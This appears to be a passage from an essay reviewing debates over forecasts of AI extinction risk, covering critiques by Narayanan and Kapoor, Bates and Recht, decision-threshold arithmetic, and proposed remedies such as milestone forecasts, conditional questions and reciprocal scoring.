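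Passing the test does not make a forecast accurate. Someone who says 5% every year, regardless of the evidence, never makes a predictable revision.

### Whether governments should use the estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor say governments should not base policy on any of these probabilities. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar events, as insurers do with car accidents. People have suggested comparing AI to the extinction of animal species or the Industrial Revolution, but we can learn little from either about the chance of losing control of a superintelligent machine.

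The second way to estimate the probability is to calculate it from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they can see from thousands of small impacts how frequency falls with size, and can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable theory of AI, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement, and a sceptic has no reason to accept that judgement unless the forecasters have a record on similar questions.

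They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They argue that scoring also encourages high estimates, because a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that happens gets an infinitely bad log score. That may be true for disasters with survivors, but nobody would be left to apply the penalty after an extinction, so a forecaster who wants a good score should, if anything, give extinction a probability of zero.

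Their case is partly about legitimacy. They think a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They oppose restrictions on AI development and prefer policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Hickman (2024), a product manager at Metaculus, argues for using probabilities because they hold forecasters accountable for their predictions about AI progress and complement scenario planning. The accountability argument works for forecasts that resolve within a few years, but not for forecasts of extinction by 2100.

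A more basic reply is that governments can't avoid acting on some view of the risk. Suppose a safety measure would cut the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth, and would cost 0.01% of what the catastrophe would destroy. It is worth its cost if

risk × 0.1 > 0.0001

which means any risk above 0.1%. Both tournament medians are above that, so the government can act without deciding between them. For a measure that costs ten times as much, the threshold is 1%, and the medians fall on opposite sides. A government that turns down the measure because nobody knows the risk is behaving as if the risk were below 1%.

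Unreliable estimates are no reason to assume that the risk is low, either. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked why, if the estimates are so unreliable, anyone should be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. The reader thought that policies should also be worthwhile if the risk turned out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor had set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, on the grounds that those who want to restrict freedom must justify their numbers. That principle concerns who has to make the case, so it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

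Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* argues that uncertainty itself supports a low estimate. The essay treats catastrophe as the result of several steps, each with a probability that could be wrong by orders of magnitude. Most combinations of those probabilities give a low risk, but a few give a very high one and pull up the average. Bates's best estimate is 1.6%, and he concludes that the true risk is more likely than not to be under 3%.

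For a decision, however, the average is what counts. If there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 30%, the overall probability of catastrophe is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30% ≈ 3.1%

A government that planned for the more likely figure of 0.1% would ignore nearly all the danger. Bates's argument is a better reason to find out which case is true than to stop worrying about the risk.

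Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, objects to putting numbers on doom. He thinks they make a political judgement look technical and exclude most of the people it affects. He compares AI forecasts to earlier warnings about overpopulation, such as *The Population Bomb*, which predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s. A computer model later made similar fears seem precise. The comparison is a useful warning, but the failure of one prediction of disaster does not show that others will fail.

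Recht also describes scenarios such as *AI 2027* as "design documents, not forecasts", because they draw on what companies plan to build with enormous budgets. If he is right, a good record of forecasting AI capabilities partly reflects companies carrying out their plans, and would be a poor guide to how well people can forecast harms that nobody intends.

Sarma and colleagues propose treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and governments could do the same for the early arrival of general AI. This works well for cheap preparations, but planners still need at least a rough idea of which scenarios are likely enough to justify expensive ones.

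### Whether faster progress means more danger

Most forecasters expected slower progress on AI benchmarks in 2026 than actually occurred. Someone who thought extinction unlikely because AI would advance slowly should therefore raise that estimate. The size of the increase depends on how much of the original estimate rested on timing:

risk by 2100 = chance of AGI by 2100 × chance that AGI causes extinction by then

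(This assumes that less capable AI could not cause extinction.)

When superforecasters in the tournament had to suppose that AGI would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. Four times their original 0.38% is about 1.5%, still only half the experts' median. The superforecasters' expectation of slower progress therefore explains a good part of the gap between the groups, but probably not all of it.

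There is less room for such a correction now, because the LEAP panel already gives AGI an 80% chance by 2100. Raising that to 100% would increase the risk by only a quarter if the second factor stayed the same. But the second factor might also rise, because an earlier arrival would leave less time for safety research and new laws.

Past underestimates of capability are much weaker evidence about the second factor. Todd acknowledges that forecasters who greatly underestimated AI's mathematical ability have so far been right to expect little effect on employment and economic output.

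Benchmarks can also exaggerate what AI does in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks AI can complete inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on benchmark scores. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario's figure is more than 110 times longer than either company's. The internal figures come from messier work than METR's tests, so they measure something different, though arguably closer to what AI would need to cause serious damage.

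AI risk also depends on how companies and governments respond, which forecasters predict less well. Nardo reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. Its technical forecasts mostly held up. For example, Kokotajlo anticipated AI agents and estimated that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Most of the essay's forecasts about politics, geopolitics and culture did not hold up. Nardo argues that these subjects increasingly determine how AI will turn out.

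A poor forecasting record on politics is a reason for wider uncertainty about AI risk, not for a higher or lower estimate, because it doesn't show whether the response to AI will be better or worse than expected. Forecasts of AI capability have also erred in both directions. The AI Futures Project, whose members are among those most worried about AI, expected faster progress in 2025 than occurred.

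### Proposed remedies

Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting intermediate milestones because forecasters can build a track record on them. Narayanan co-wrote the paper by Murphy and colleagues that introduced the LEAP panel.

Milestones that are both clear and relevant are hard to find. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay, the combined forecast of more than 1,300 Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by scores on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Sarma and colleagues suggest signs more closely connected to the danger, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself or automating more than half of AI research.

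A milestone can help settle the dispute over risk only if the two sides expect different results. Suppose a reader trusts the experts and the superforecasters equally and puts the risk at about 1.7%, the average of their medians. Suppose also that the experts give some milestone a 60% chance and the superforecasters give it 20%. If it happens, the reader should trust the experts three times as much as the superforecasters, which raises the estimate to 2.3%. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 1.3%. Even these small changes assume that whoever is right about the milestone is also more likely to be right about extinction.

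A second proposal is to ask conditional questions. Sarma and colleagues point out that a 20% forecast is of little use to officials who want to know whether a policy would change that probability. Forecasters could instead give the chance of a serious AI accident by 2030 with and without mandatory safety testing. Only one of the two forecasts can be scored, because the government will either require testing or not.

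Such answers can also mislead. A government might require testing because AI already looked dangerous. Accidents could then be more common with testing, even if testing prevents some of them. Alexander describes the same problem in forecasts of how an election will affect the economy, where a bad economy can also decide the election.

AI systems could answer thousands of conditional questions cheaply, but Alexander reports that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions in tests about a year earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute is now using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilizations, to study causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which is impossible with real policies. Accurate forecasts in the game would show that a system can reason about causes, but not that it understands AI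 risk.

The third proposal is reciprocal scoring, the 2022 tournament's method of rewarding people for predicting each other's answers to long-range questions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it worked as well as ordinary scoring in a study of Covid-19 policies, but point out that it assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to predict each other's answers.

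Scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other may not make their estimates of extinction risk from AI more accurate. A diligent forecaster could find plenty of evidence about Covid-19, but there is much less about extinction. The tournament's medians are also public, so people in a future tournament could score well by staying close to 3% or 0.38%. Their answers might then converge without anyone having learned more about the risk.
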